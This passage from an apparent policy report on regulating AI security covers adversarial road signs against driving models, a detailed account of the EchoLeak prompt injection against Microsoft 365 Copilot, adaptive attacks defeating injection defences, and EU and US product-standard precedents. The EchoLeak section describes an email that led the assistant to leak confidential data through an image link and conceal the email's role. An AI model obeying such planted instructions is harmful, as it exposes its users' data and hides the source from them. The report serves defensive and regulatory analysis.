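Signs with plain instructions could fail. In one scene, DriveLM correctly decided to stop for pedestrians even though someone was holding a sign that read "Proceed", but it decided to drive on when the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the system's standing instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand, which may be harder with a commercial car. The published stickers did badly on real products, so these success rates shouldn't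 be read as forecasts for cars on sale.

The weakness appears to be widespread in the underlying models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading printed text reduced accuracy by an average of 26%. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A car under this attack might reach the right decision too late, so a test that counts only wrong answers could miss the problem.

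A car is in one respect harder to defend than software that ranks job applications. The software can discard text that a human reader couldn't see, but that filter wouldn't remove the signs in *CHAI*, which are readable. A car that ignored all text would miss legitimate signs such as "Road closed".

### Who has to test

Suppose a manufacturer's security engineer receives a report about a sticker that hides stop signs from cars. She finds no such threat in Annex 5, and R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Since nobody has tampered with a component, she sends the report to the safety team. The safety engineer sends it back because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and someone designed the sticker to fool the car. As a result, nobody tests the car, although both engineers have a defensible reading of their own rules.

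The security engineer could argue that this is a question of robustness, because a car should recognise a stop sign whatever is stuck to it. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, gives her some support because it directly addresses the lack of robustness in neural networks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) also argues for using AI standards alongside established safety standards. Its case studies show dangerous perception errors even in components that a conventional safety analysis had classed as needing no special safety measures.

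Other safety rules are less help. The assessment of fully automated vehicles under European Union rules relies heavily on traffic scenarios. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) is a standard for scenario-based safety testing on motorways, but its scope excludes misuse and cybersecurity.

The AI Act doesn't resolve the dispute yet either. Its distinction between robustness and cybersecurity is debatable, and its high-risk requirements apply to cars only through vehicle-approval law. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) call for a clear definition of which AI systems in a car count as safety components, since the requirements would apply only to those.

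The better reading is that R155 already makes the security team responsible for attacks that alter road signs. ISO 21448 expressly excludes deliberate attacks, whereas R155 has no exclusion for altered scenes and requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment. Public bodies also treat these attacks as a security problem. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists "road sign modification" and deliberately triggered machine-learning errors among the risks that manufacturers should consider. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers physical attacks on vehicle AI in a report on the cybersecurity of autonomous driving.

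On this reading, an authority can refuse approval to a manufacturer that ignored altered signs, but it first has to notice the omission. Adding altered signs to Annex 5 would make this much easier, because failure to consider a listed threat is a reason to refuse approval under R155. The new entry would need its own countermeasures, such as checking signs against a map.

An authority can already include altered signs in its sample tests without waiting for an amendment, since those tests are not limited to the risks the manufacturer rates as high. Before granting its first approval by a new method, it must share the method with the authorities of other countries, who could then copy the test. Wang and colleagues needed only a little over two hours of driving per car to test 14 signs three times each. Preparing the stickers takes more work, since none of the three methods for making them had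 public code and the team had to rebuild them all.

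## Prompt injection: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An attacker could have stolen a company's confidential data by sending an email to one employee. EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection, like the white text in a CV, but it worked against a widely used product whose maker held security certificates and had built defences against this kind of attack.

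### What one email could do

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching her mailbox, files and chats, then giving the results to a language model. Anyone who can email her can therefore get text into the model's input. Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how his team at Aim exploited this.

The team wrote an email instructing its reader to add the most sensitive information available to a web address on the attacker's server. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search could retrieve the email along with her documents. The model followed the instruction and put an image with that address into its answer. Her browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

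The attack bypassed several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened text for injected instructions, but it missed the email because the wording seemed addressed to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. A browser rule permitted images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch content from any address. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't show the employee where the problem came from.

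Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack still depended on her asking Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, so the team split a long email into sections on common subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and put the same instructions in each. The attack could expose anything in the model's context at the time, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

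Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to the public record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both rated the attack as easy to carry out from outside, with serious consequences for confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted harm beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity.

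Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, mentions changes that strip the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and new options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA also lists no exploitation. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Microsoft runs the servers that would hold most of the evidence.

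### The certificates and what they covered

Microsoft 365 held a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. The certification body BSI carried out its annual audit from 24 to 28 February 2025, after Aim had reported EchoLeak and before Microsoft fixed it. Read's *Assessment Report* records that the certificate's scope now included Copilot and that the auditors found no nonconformities.

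The ISO/IEC 27001 part of the audit covered all of Microsoft 365 in two and a half days. The findings on Copilot fill less than a page. In them, the auditors list its main components, note that users' access tokens pass between them, and conclude that Copilot follows the same requirements as every other Microsoft 365 service. None of the audit's findings mentions prompt injection.

The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms only that Microsoft has implemented general principles for managing information security, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 27001 overview*. Customers may have found it hard to tell that Copilot was covered, since the overview's long list of Office services didn't name it.

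Copilot also obtained an AI-specific certificate while the flaw was still open. On 25 March 2025, Bell (2025) announced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* that an independent certifier had validated Microsoft's framework for managing the risks of Copilot. Like ISO/IEC 27001 for security, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI, so an auditor can approve how a firm handles AI risks without attacking the model. Copilot passed again in 2026 with no nonconformities. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* lists governance, risk assessment, data management and human oversight among the areas covered.

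A third kind of assurance came later through SOC 2, an American form of audit report on a service provider's controls. *Staying Ahead of Compliance* (georgerozo, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, reports that by August 2025 Copilot was part of the company's Type 1 audits, which examine the design of controls. Microsoft planned to add it in 2026 to the more demanding Type 2 audits, which test whether the controls worked over a period.

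A flaw in a certified product does not show that the certificate caused or hid the flaw. Microsoft had built a classifier, a link filter and a browser rule that this attack had to get past, so it had not stopped working to prevent such attacks after it was certified. Nobody knows whether it would have tested Copilot more thoroughly without the certificates. The certificates were also voluntary and gave Microsoft no presumption of compliance under EU law.

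The case shows how little a buyer can infer from such certificates. A company that took both as evidence in April 2025 that Copilot could resist hidden instructions would have been wrong, even though neither certificate contained a false statement.

### Instructions and data in one channel

EchoLeak's public record lists it under a long-established class of software flaw, in which a program fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input. Aim's email contained no such elements, and it got past the classifier because its instructions were in ordinary English, like a message between colleagues.

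David C warns security professionals against likening prompt injection to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor can then type a database command in the surname field, and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the surname apart, so the database treats anything in the field as a name. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

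A language model receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate field for data, and predicts the next token. A developer can mark the email as data, but the marks are also tokens in that sequence, and the model may ignore them. David C, who uses the example of a CV with hidden text, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. This judgement is about current language models and may not hold for a different architecture.

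He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into doing something the program is allowed to do but the attacker isn't. Copilot was allowed to read the employee's files and the attacker wasn't, so the attacker had Copilot read them.

Ordinary access control struggles with this because nobody exceeds their permissions. An auditor would normally check whether Copilot can see anything the employee can't, and Copilot would pass because it worked with her access tokens. The auditor should instead check whether Copilot, while reading a stranger's email, can see anything the stranger can't. Ravia similarly describes EchoLeak as a breach of least privilege in which an outsider's email reached data from inside the organisation.

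### How well the defences hold

Developers have proposed many defences against injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, two of which were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

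The difference lies in the attack methods. The earlier tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program repeatedly revises an attack's wording based on the system's responses, keeping what worked. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
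|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model gives it more attention | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
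| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and checks whether the same actions recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With a fixed list of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless. One claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A detector that blocked such sentences would also block much real office email. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

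These rates don't measure the chance that a single email will work, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and often some feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, that a stranger emailing a company wouldn't get. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

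An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose a defence stops 99% of malicious emails, and the attacker sends one to each of 500 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

The results also affect what a compliance test can prove. If the careful maker of the CV ranker wrote all 500 test CVs in advance, the 2.4% failure rate measured resistance only to those texts. A tester who rewrote the attacks that failed and tried again would probably find a much higher failure rate. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A standard that set a pass mark on a fixed list of attacks could therefore certify some of the weakest products. Firms have little official guidance on better tests, since Article 15 of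 the AI Act doesn't name prompt injection and the draft AI standard covers generative models only briefly.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The best case for general security controls starts from the assumption that someone will fool the model. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, a short commentary on Ravia's report, says he had already seen this type of theft in a dozen products. The theft requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way to send data out. A designer can prevent it by removing any one of these, even if the model is fooled.

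David C similarly recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Copilot could then summarise a stranger's email but couldn't open the company's files while doing so. For more elaborate designs, he points to a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through system design.

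EchoLeak is fairly good evidence for this approach. Copilot couldn't send emails, so Aim's team had to find an indirect way to get the data out. The browser rule blocked their first attempt, which used an image, even though the model had done everything they wanted. They got past the rule through a SharePoint service, but only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Using the Teams service instead meant she didn't have to do anything. Conventional controls therefore held for some time after the AI-specific classifier had failed, until a conventional mistake in the list of approved domains let the data out.

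*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, but the theft succeeded only if the user clicked the link.

General standards have headings for these measures. Reddy and Gujral match every step of EchoLeak to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, including least privilege, input validation and limits on where information may flow. But they did so in hindsight, when they knew what to look for. They also ran no experiments, and their predictions don't entirely agree with each other. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table, an internal-only default fails to stop the final theft. Strict browser rules and human approval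 both do better in the table.

Customers may have been able to limit Copilot. Ravia wrote that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But the Q&A in Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions that organisations could label sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. Aim sells a product against such attacks, so it had some interest in making customers seem unable to protect themselves. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

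The limits make the assistant less useful. A sales team that deals with customers by email all day would get little from an assistant that ignores outside messages. Requiring human approval is less restrictive at first, but an employee who has to approve forty actions a day will soon approve them without reading. Approval also protects only against actions that someone has recognised as sensitive. In EchoLeak, the data left when an image loaded, and few designers would have thought to ask the user to approve that.

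Limits on privileges do little to protect a CV ranker, but scoring each CV in a separate run of the model can help somewhat. A hidden instruction can then raise its author's score but can't lower anyone else's, and a recruiter can compare the top few CVs with their scores.

General controls could therefore have prevented EchoLeak, and they would probably do more against the next such attack than another classifier. But a firm has to apply them as if the author of every document the assistant reads could give it instructions. A security team that doesn't know about prompt injection has no reason to do this, and it can show an auditor in good faith that the assistant has only its user's permissions.

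### What it means to fix the vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act and many other security rules include a duty to fix vulnerabilities, which makes most sense if a fixed flaw stays fixed. Microsoft closed the route Aim had found, but Copilot still contains a language model that can mistake text in an email for an instruction.

In June 2026 The Next Web reported that three more bugs, in Copilot's enterprise search, had let an attacker steal emails and files if the user clicked one link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August Microsoft patched another flaw, in which a crafted web address carried the injected instructions. Vulnerability records aren't much help in counting such cases. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a critical flaw in Word's version of Copilot as "command injection", which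 could mean a prompt injection or an ordinary software error.

On a narrow reading of the duty, a manufacturer must fix each reported route. An authority can easily check this, and Microsoft would have complied, although its fix took about four months. But a manufacturer could stay compliant for years while attackers found one route after another. Ravia's team had several ways to write a link that the filter missed and two services that bypassed the browser rule, so patching any one of them would have left the others open.

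On a broad reading, the model's tendency to follow injected instructions is the vulnerability, which would rule out nearly every product that reads outside text. David C accepts this conclusion for some products, saying that a system may not be a good use for a language model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

A more workable reading would treat the whole path from the attacker's text to the damage as the vulnerability. In EchoLeak, that path ran from a stranger's email, through the employee's files, to an outside server. A manufacturer can't make the model immune, but it can close the path. An authority can test this by assuming that the model obeys the attacker and checking whether the damage can still occur. The manufacturer would also have to look for similar paths after each report. For damage that it can't prevent this way, such as a biased ranking, it would measure how often adaptive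 attacks succeed and tell its customers the results.

Microsoft's own targets, as Read records them, allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 90 for moderate ones, counted from the release of a patch. Counting from that date makes sense when a supplier issues the patch and Microsoft has to install it. It doesn't work for a flaw like EchoLeak, because Microsoft had to devise the fix itself and the allotted time would start only when most of the work was done.

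Severity scores are also an unreliable guide to urgency. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports two scores for the June 2026 flaw, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. On the usual scale, scores of 7 and above count as high and those just below count as medium, so a firm with targets like Microsoft's could have either 30 or 90 days to fix the same flaw. The score would matter much less if the deadline ran from the day the flaw was reported and the firm had to cut off the assistant's access to outside text or to private data immediately, until the fix was ready.

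## European product standards that missed a hazard

The AI Act's presumptions are still untested, but some harmonised standards in older areas of EU product law failed to cover a serious hazard. These cases give an idea of how long such a gap can last and how manufacturers respond.

### How the EU limits a presumption

The *safeguard procedure*, in which the Commission reviews an authority's restriction on a particular product, can be slow. France halted sales of the iPhone 12 in September 2023 because the phone exceeded a limit on the radio energy that a user's body absorbs. Nearly two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025) ruled on whether France's measure was justified.

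A member state or the European Parliament can raise a *formal objection*, arguing that a standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults a committee of member states and can then remove the standard's reference from the Official Journal or keep it there with a restriction. A restriction identifies the clauses that give no presumption of conformity, while the rest of the standard still gives it.

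Manufacturers aren't supposed to wait for either procedure. Under the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard must still check whether the standard covers all the product's risks. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must address the remaining risks directly under the law. Bitkom's *Conformity assessment without hEN* (2025) gives similar advice on listed standards that have fallen behind the state of the art, and notes that new versions are often late.

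### Blind spots around earth-moving machines

The driver of an excavator can't see all of the ground around it. The harmonised standard for earth-moving machinery, EN 474-1, addressed this with a visibility test from the international standard ISO 5006. According to the trade magazine iVT International, the 2006 version of the test checked what the driver could see on a circle on the ground 12 metres from the machine and along a rectangle 1 metre from its edges, where testers moved a post 1.5 metres high. The driver didn't have to see anything between the two.

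A machine could therefore pass with a large blind spot behind it. The post was also taller than many of the people at risk, so a driver might see the top of it but not a worker kneeling in the same place. Britain's workplace safety regulator later suggested a height of 1.2 metres to represent someone crouching.

A German citizen sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents with machines built to the standard EN 474-1. A formal objection to the standard was filed on 27 March 2014, according to CECE (2017), the European association of construction equipment manufacturers. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), the European Commission agreed that machines built to the standard did not let drivers see well enough to work without risk to themselves or others. Its warning took effect on 28 January 2015 and removed the presumption of conformity for the clause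 on visibility.

The Commission issued the warning only ten months after the objection, although the petitions had begun the process several years earlier. Repairing the standard took much longer. ISO published a new version of the test in 2017 that, according to CECE's *Operators field of view*, addressed all five improvements requested by market surveillance authorities. The Commission still wasn't satisfied with EN 474-1 as it applied to hydraulic excavators. In 2021 it published an unclear restriction that confused visibility with a separate fault in the couplings for attachments, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) had to split the restriction in two. A decision of July 2023, more than eight years after the warning, listed a 2022 version of the standard with no restriction on visibility.

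Many manufacturers had apparently designed their machines around the ISO 5006 test, although the law had always required them to protect people the test didn't cover. HSE's *Earth Moving Machinery* (2015), a safety alert from the British regulator, acknowledges that the standard drove the design of many current machines and that manufacturers might be unable to change them at once. The regulator told manufacturers to review their visibility assessments and, if a redesign would take time, to give buyers a map of the blind spots.

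Manufacturers disputed this account. CECE's *Formal objection against EN 474-1 referring ISO 5006* (2016) says many suppliers had long done more than the minimum, and that no authority had taken safeguard action over visibility. The lack of safeguard action is weaker evidence than it seems, because authorities must presume that a product following a listed standard complies unless they have good reason to think otherwise. Little enforcement would therefore be expected while the presumption was in place.

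KAN and CECE also disagreed about paperwork. According to KAN (2014), manufacturers would now have to describe in their technical documentation how they had assessed the risk and what they had done about visibility. CECE told its members that they had to assess visibility directly against the law but didn't need any additional documents. CECE is right about manufacturers that had already made and recorded a proper assessment of their own, but those that had only run the ISO test had a lot of documentation to write.

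Removing the presumption also caused problems. KHL's *Earthmoving machine uncertainty* (2015) reports complaints from the German manufacturers' association, VDMA, that neither manufacturers nor operators knew how to meet the law. Some customers fitted their own cameras. However, KAN's *Standardization of earthmoving machinery* cites French research suggesting that better direct visibility could prevent about a third of the accidents or make them much less severe.

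The visibility test resembles testing against a fixed list of prompt injections. Both give the manufacturer a definite target, and a product can meet it while remaining dangerous just outside what the testers measure.

### Chain attachments for brush cutters

A brush cutter is a hand-held machine that cuts weeds and small trees, usually with a cord or a one-piece metal blade. Some companies sold attachments made of linked metal parts, such as chains, which owners could fit to another manufacturer's machine. The links could break on a stone and fly off at high speed, and the machine's guard wasn't strong enough to stop them.

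The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 January 2012* (2012) gives the dates. Sweden told the Commission and the other member states in September 2008 that the attachments were dangerous. In May 2010 the United Kingdom reported that a link from a chain had killed a bystander, and the following month it asked for an EU-wide ban. The Commission adopted one in January 2012, three years and four months after Sweden's warning and about 20 months after the report of the death, even though the garden machinery industry had supported a ban since November 2010. Member states had until 30 April to apply it.

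The harmonised standard for brush cutters, EN ISO 11806, had tests for the strength of cutting attachments and for thrown objects. But attachments with more than one metal part weren't anticipated when the standard was written, and HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, describes them as excluded from its scope. The maker of such an attachment therefore couldn't claim a presumption of conformity under it, and the manufacturer of the brush cutter hadn't included the attachment in its own risk assessment.

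Despite the omission, the Commission acted against the attachments under the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines. It directly applied the directive's general requirements on parts breaking up and objects being thrown out. It also cited the standard against the attachments, as evidence of the safety that manufacturers could achieve with one-piece blades. An authority could apply Article 15 of the AI Act similarly to an attack that no standard mentions, but only if a rule that deems the product compliant doesn't prevent it.

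The attachments also resemble AI components that one company adds to another's product. If a customer connects an outside language model to a certified database, the database maker's assessment may be sound but not cover the combination.

### Passwords that users could skip

The EN 18031 standards cover the security of internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones, smart toys and payment devices. Clauses on default passwords in each of the three parts let manufacturers give users the option of having no password. The European Commission concluded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) that this would leave the risk of unauthorised access unaddressed, so it listed the standards with a restriction. A product gets no presumption of conformity under them if it lets users choose not to set and use a password.

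The decision took effect on 30 January 2025, six months before the legal requirements began to apply. The standards date from 2024, so the Commission corrected the fault within about a year. It had compared the standards with the law before listing them, so it didn't need an accident or a petition to reveal the fault.

This restriction depends on the product's design. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, a manufacturer whose product always requires a password can still assess it without an outside body, provided no other restriction applies. If users can skip the password, the product needs an outside assessment. The Commission also restricted the presumption for toys and childcare equipment, whose manufacturers lose it if they use an access control method that doesn't ensure parental control. Manufacturers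 therefore have a good reason to choose the safer design, because it is also cheaper to assess.

Another restriction excludes the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance", which explain risks and give examples but set no specifications. AI standards may similarly mention an attack in an introduction without requiring any defence. If the Commission follows the same approach, that mention will not give a manufacturer a presumption of compliance regarding the attack.

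A similar restriction could work for the AI standard prEN 18282. The Commission could deny the presumption of compliance to any system that reads outside text unless the manufacturer has tested it with adaptive prompt injections. This would be quicker than rewriting the standard and would not affect manufacturers of systems that never read outside text.

The Commission's check before listing a standard is useful, but it can miss hazards. In April 2022 the Commission listed EN 1501-5, a standard for the lifting devices on refuse lorries, after concluding that it satisfied the safety requirements it aimed to cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546* (2026) reversed part of that conclusion almost four years later. The standard didn't ensure protection for workers who might get caught in the lift during ordinary tasks such as clearing spilt rubbish or loading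 large items by hand, especially in automatic mode. It also didn't ensure that the lift would remain safe in the event of foreseeable human error.

| Product | Hazard missed | First dated warning | Commission's correction | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-moving machines | People in blind spots | 27 March 2014, with petitions earlier | 28 January 2015 | 10 months, but several years from the petitions |
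| Brush-cutter attachments | Chains that break and fly off | September 2008 | 19 January 2012 | 3 years 4 months |
| Connected radio equipment | Access without a password | Review before listing | 30 January 2025 | About a year at most |
| Refuse lorries | Workers caught in the lift | 7 November 2025 at the latest | 13 March 2026 | At least 4 months |

Once the Commission formally took up a problem with a standard, it could restrict the presumption of compliance within months. Most of the delay came from noticing the hazard and from rewriting the standard afterwards. For attacks on AI models, noticing the hazard will probably take the longest. A death on a building site leads to an investigation, but a job applicant may never find out that they lost to someone who hid white text in a CV to manipulate the screening model.

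### The PIP implants: a failure to check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to sell breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but it secretly filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. By the time French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The rules already prohibited the substitution, so a better product standard would have made no difference.

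The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German company that PIP had hired in 1997 to assess its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 16 February 2017 in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), TÜV made eight announced visits between November 1998 and January 2006 but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff prepared for the visits by hiding the industrial gel and the records of its purchase.

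Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. A German court asked the Court of Justice what the Medical Devices Directive required of a notified body.

The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a body that had culpably failed in its duties. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

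The judgment is a fair reading of the directive, which allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. But the rule works badly as a way of catching fraud, because auditors have to look harder only when there is evidence, and they are unlikely to find any if they look only at what the manufacturer has prepared for an announced visit.

EU legislators changed the rule for medical devices with the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act's procedure for assessment by a notified body, which most makers of high-risk AI systems won't go through, requires periodic audits and allows the body to run more tests on the AI system, but doesn't require unannounced visits.

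A dishonest AI company could easily repeat PIP's trick by submitting a well-defended model for assessment and then selling a cheaper one with the same interface. An assessor could detect the switch by buying the product anonymously and running the original tests again.

### What happens when auditors have reason to be accurate

PIP chose and paid its own auditor, as manufacturers normally do under EU product law. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested how much this arrangement matters. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator.

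The experiment covered 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often wrote down readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

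This evidence is unusually good because factories were assigned to the new system at random. It shows that honest checking can change what firms do, and that a certificate can be almost worthless when the firm controls the auditor's income. The researchers made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to check than a model's resistance to attack. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but two testers who attack the same model may get quite different results because one is more inventive.

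*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors had been concentrating on factories they suspected of the worst pollution, and the economists estimate that these targeted inspections each reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. For AI products, this favours sending a few skilled attackers to the systems most exposed to outside text over giving every system the same short test.

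Evidence on whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution is mixed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that had no outside audits at the time, reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, reduced their pollution faster than others. Outside audits may explain the difference, but firms chose whether to join either programme, and statistical adjustments can't fully separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't.

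### The missing measurement

These studies measure the effects of audits and certificates, but none measures how a presumption of conformity affects a manufacturer's own testing. No other study seems to have measured this directly either. Doing so would require comparing how much a firm tests for hazards outside the standard, which firms rarely publish, with how much it would test for them without the presumption, which nobody can observe.

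The Commission's restrictions make it possible to avoid this problem, because they remove the presumption for one hazard on a known date but not for others. A researcher could have compared the technical files for excavators from 2014 and 2016, counting the files with visibility tests that went beyond ISO 5006. Files with extra tests for a hazard whose clause kept its presumption would serve as the comparison. If extra testing had risen from 10% to 40% of files for visibility, and from 10% to 15% for the other hazard, the difference between the two increases, 25 percentage points, would be a rough estimate of the effect of removing the presumption. The estimate would probably be too high, because the warning also drew manufacturers' attention to the accidents.

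It may be too late to do this for excavators. Manufacturers have to keep a machine's technical file for only ten years after making it, so many of the files from 2014 may be gone. The refuse lorry standard is a better candidate because its restriction dates from March 2026, and the files from before and after it should still exist. Market surveillance authorities already have the power to request them.

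## United States drug and device law: approval as a shield from lawsuits

In the United States, people injured by a product usually sue its manufacturer under state law, but federal preemption blocks these lawsuits for some drugs and medical devices. Five Supreme Court rulings between 1996 and 2013 largely settled which manufacturers have this protection. Researchers have compared what firms did before and after one of these rulings.

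### Two devices and two kinds of review

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device from the early 1970s, injured thousands of women, and in 1976 Congress passed a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much wider powers over medical devices. The law also stops states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

A new high-risk device normally needs *premarket approval*. The FDA examines its design, manufacture and labelling, and approves it only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Most devices reach the market through *clearance*, also called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an approval and 20 on a clearance, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc.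 v. Lohr* (1996). In the 1990s, approval cost $111,000 to $828,000 per device and clearance no more than $2,000, according to an opinion of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Lora Lohr received a Medtronic pacemaker in 1987. Three years later it failed, probably because of a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 and warned that clearance was not an endorsement of its safety. The U.S. Supreme Court let her sue over the design because the FDA had cleared the lead as equivalent to devices already on the market, not as safe. The FDA had never required the lead to have a particular design, so a jury could find the design defective without contradicting any federal requirement.

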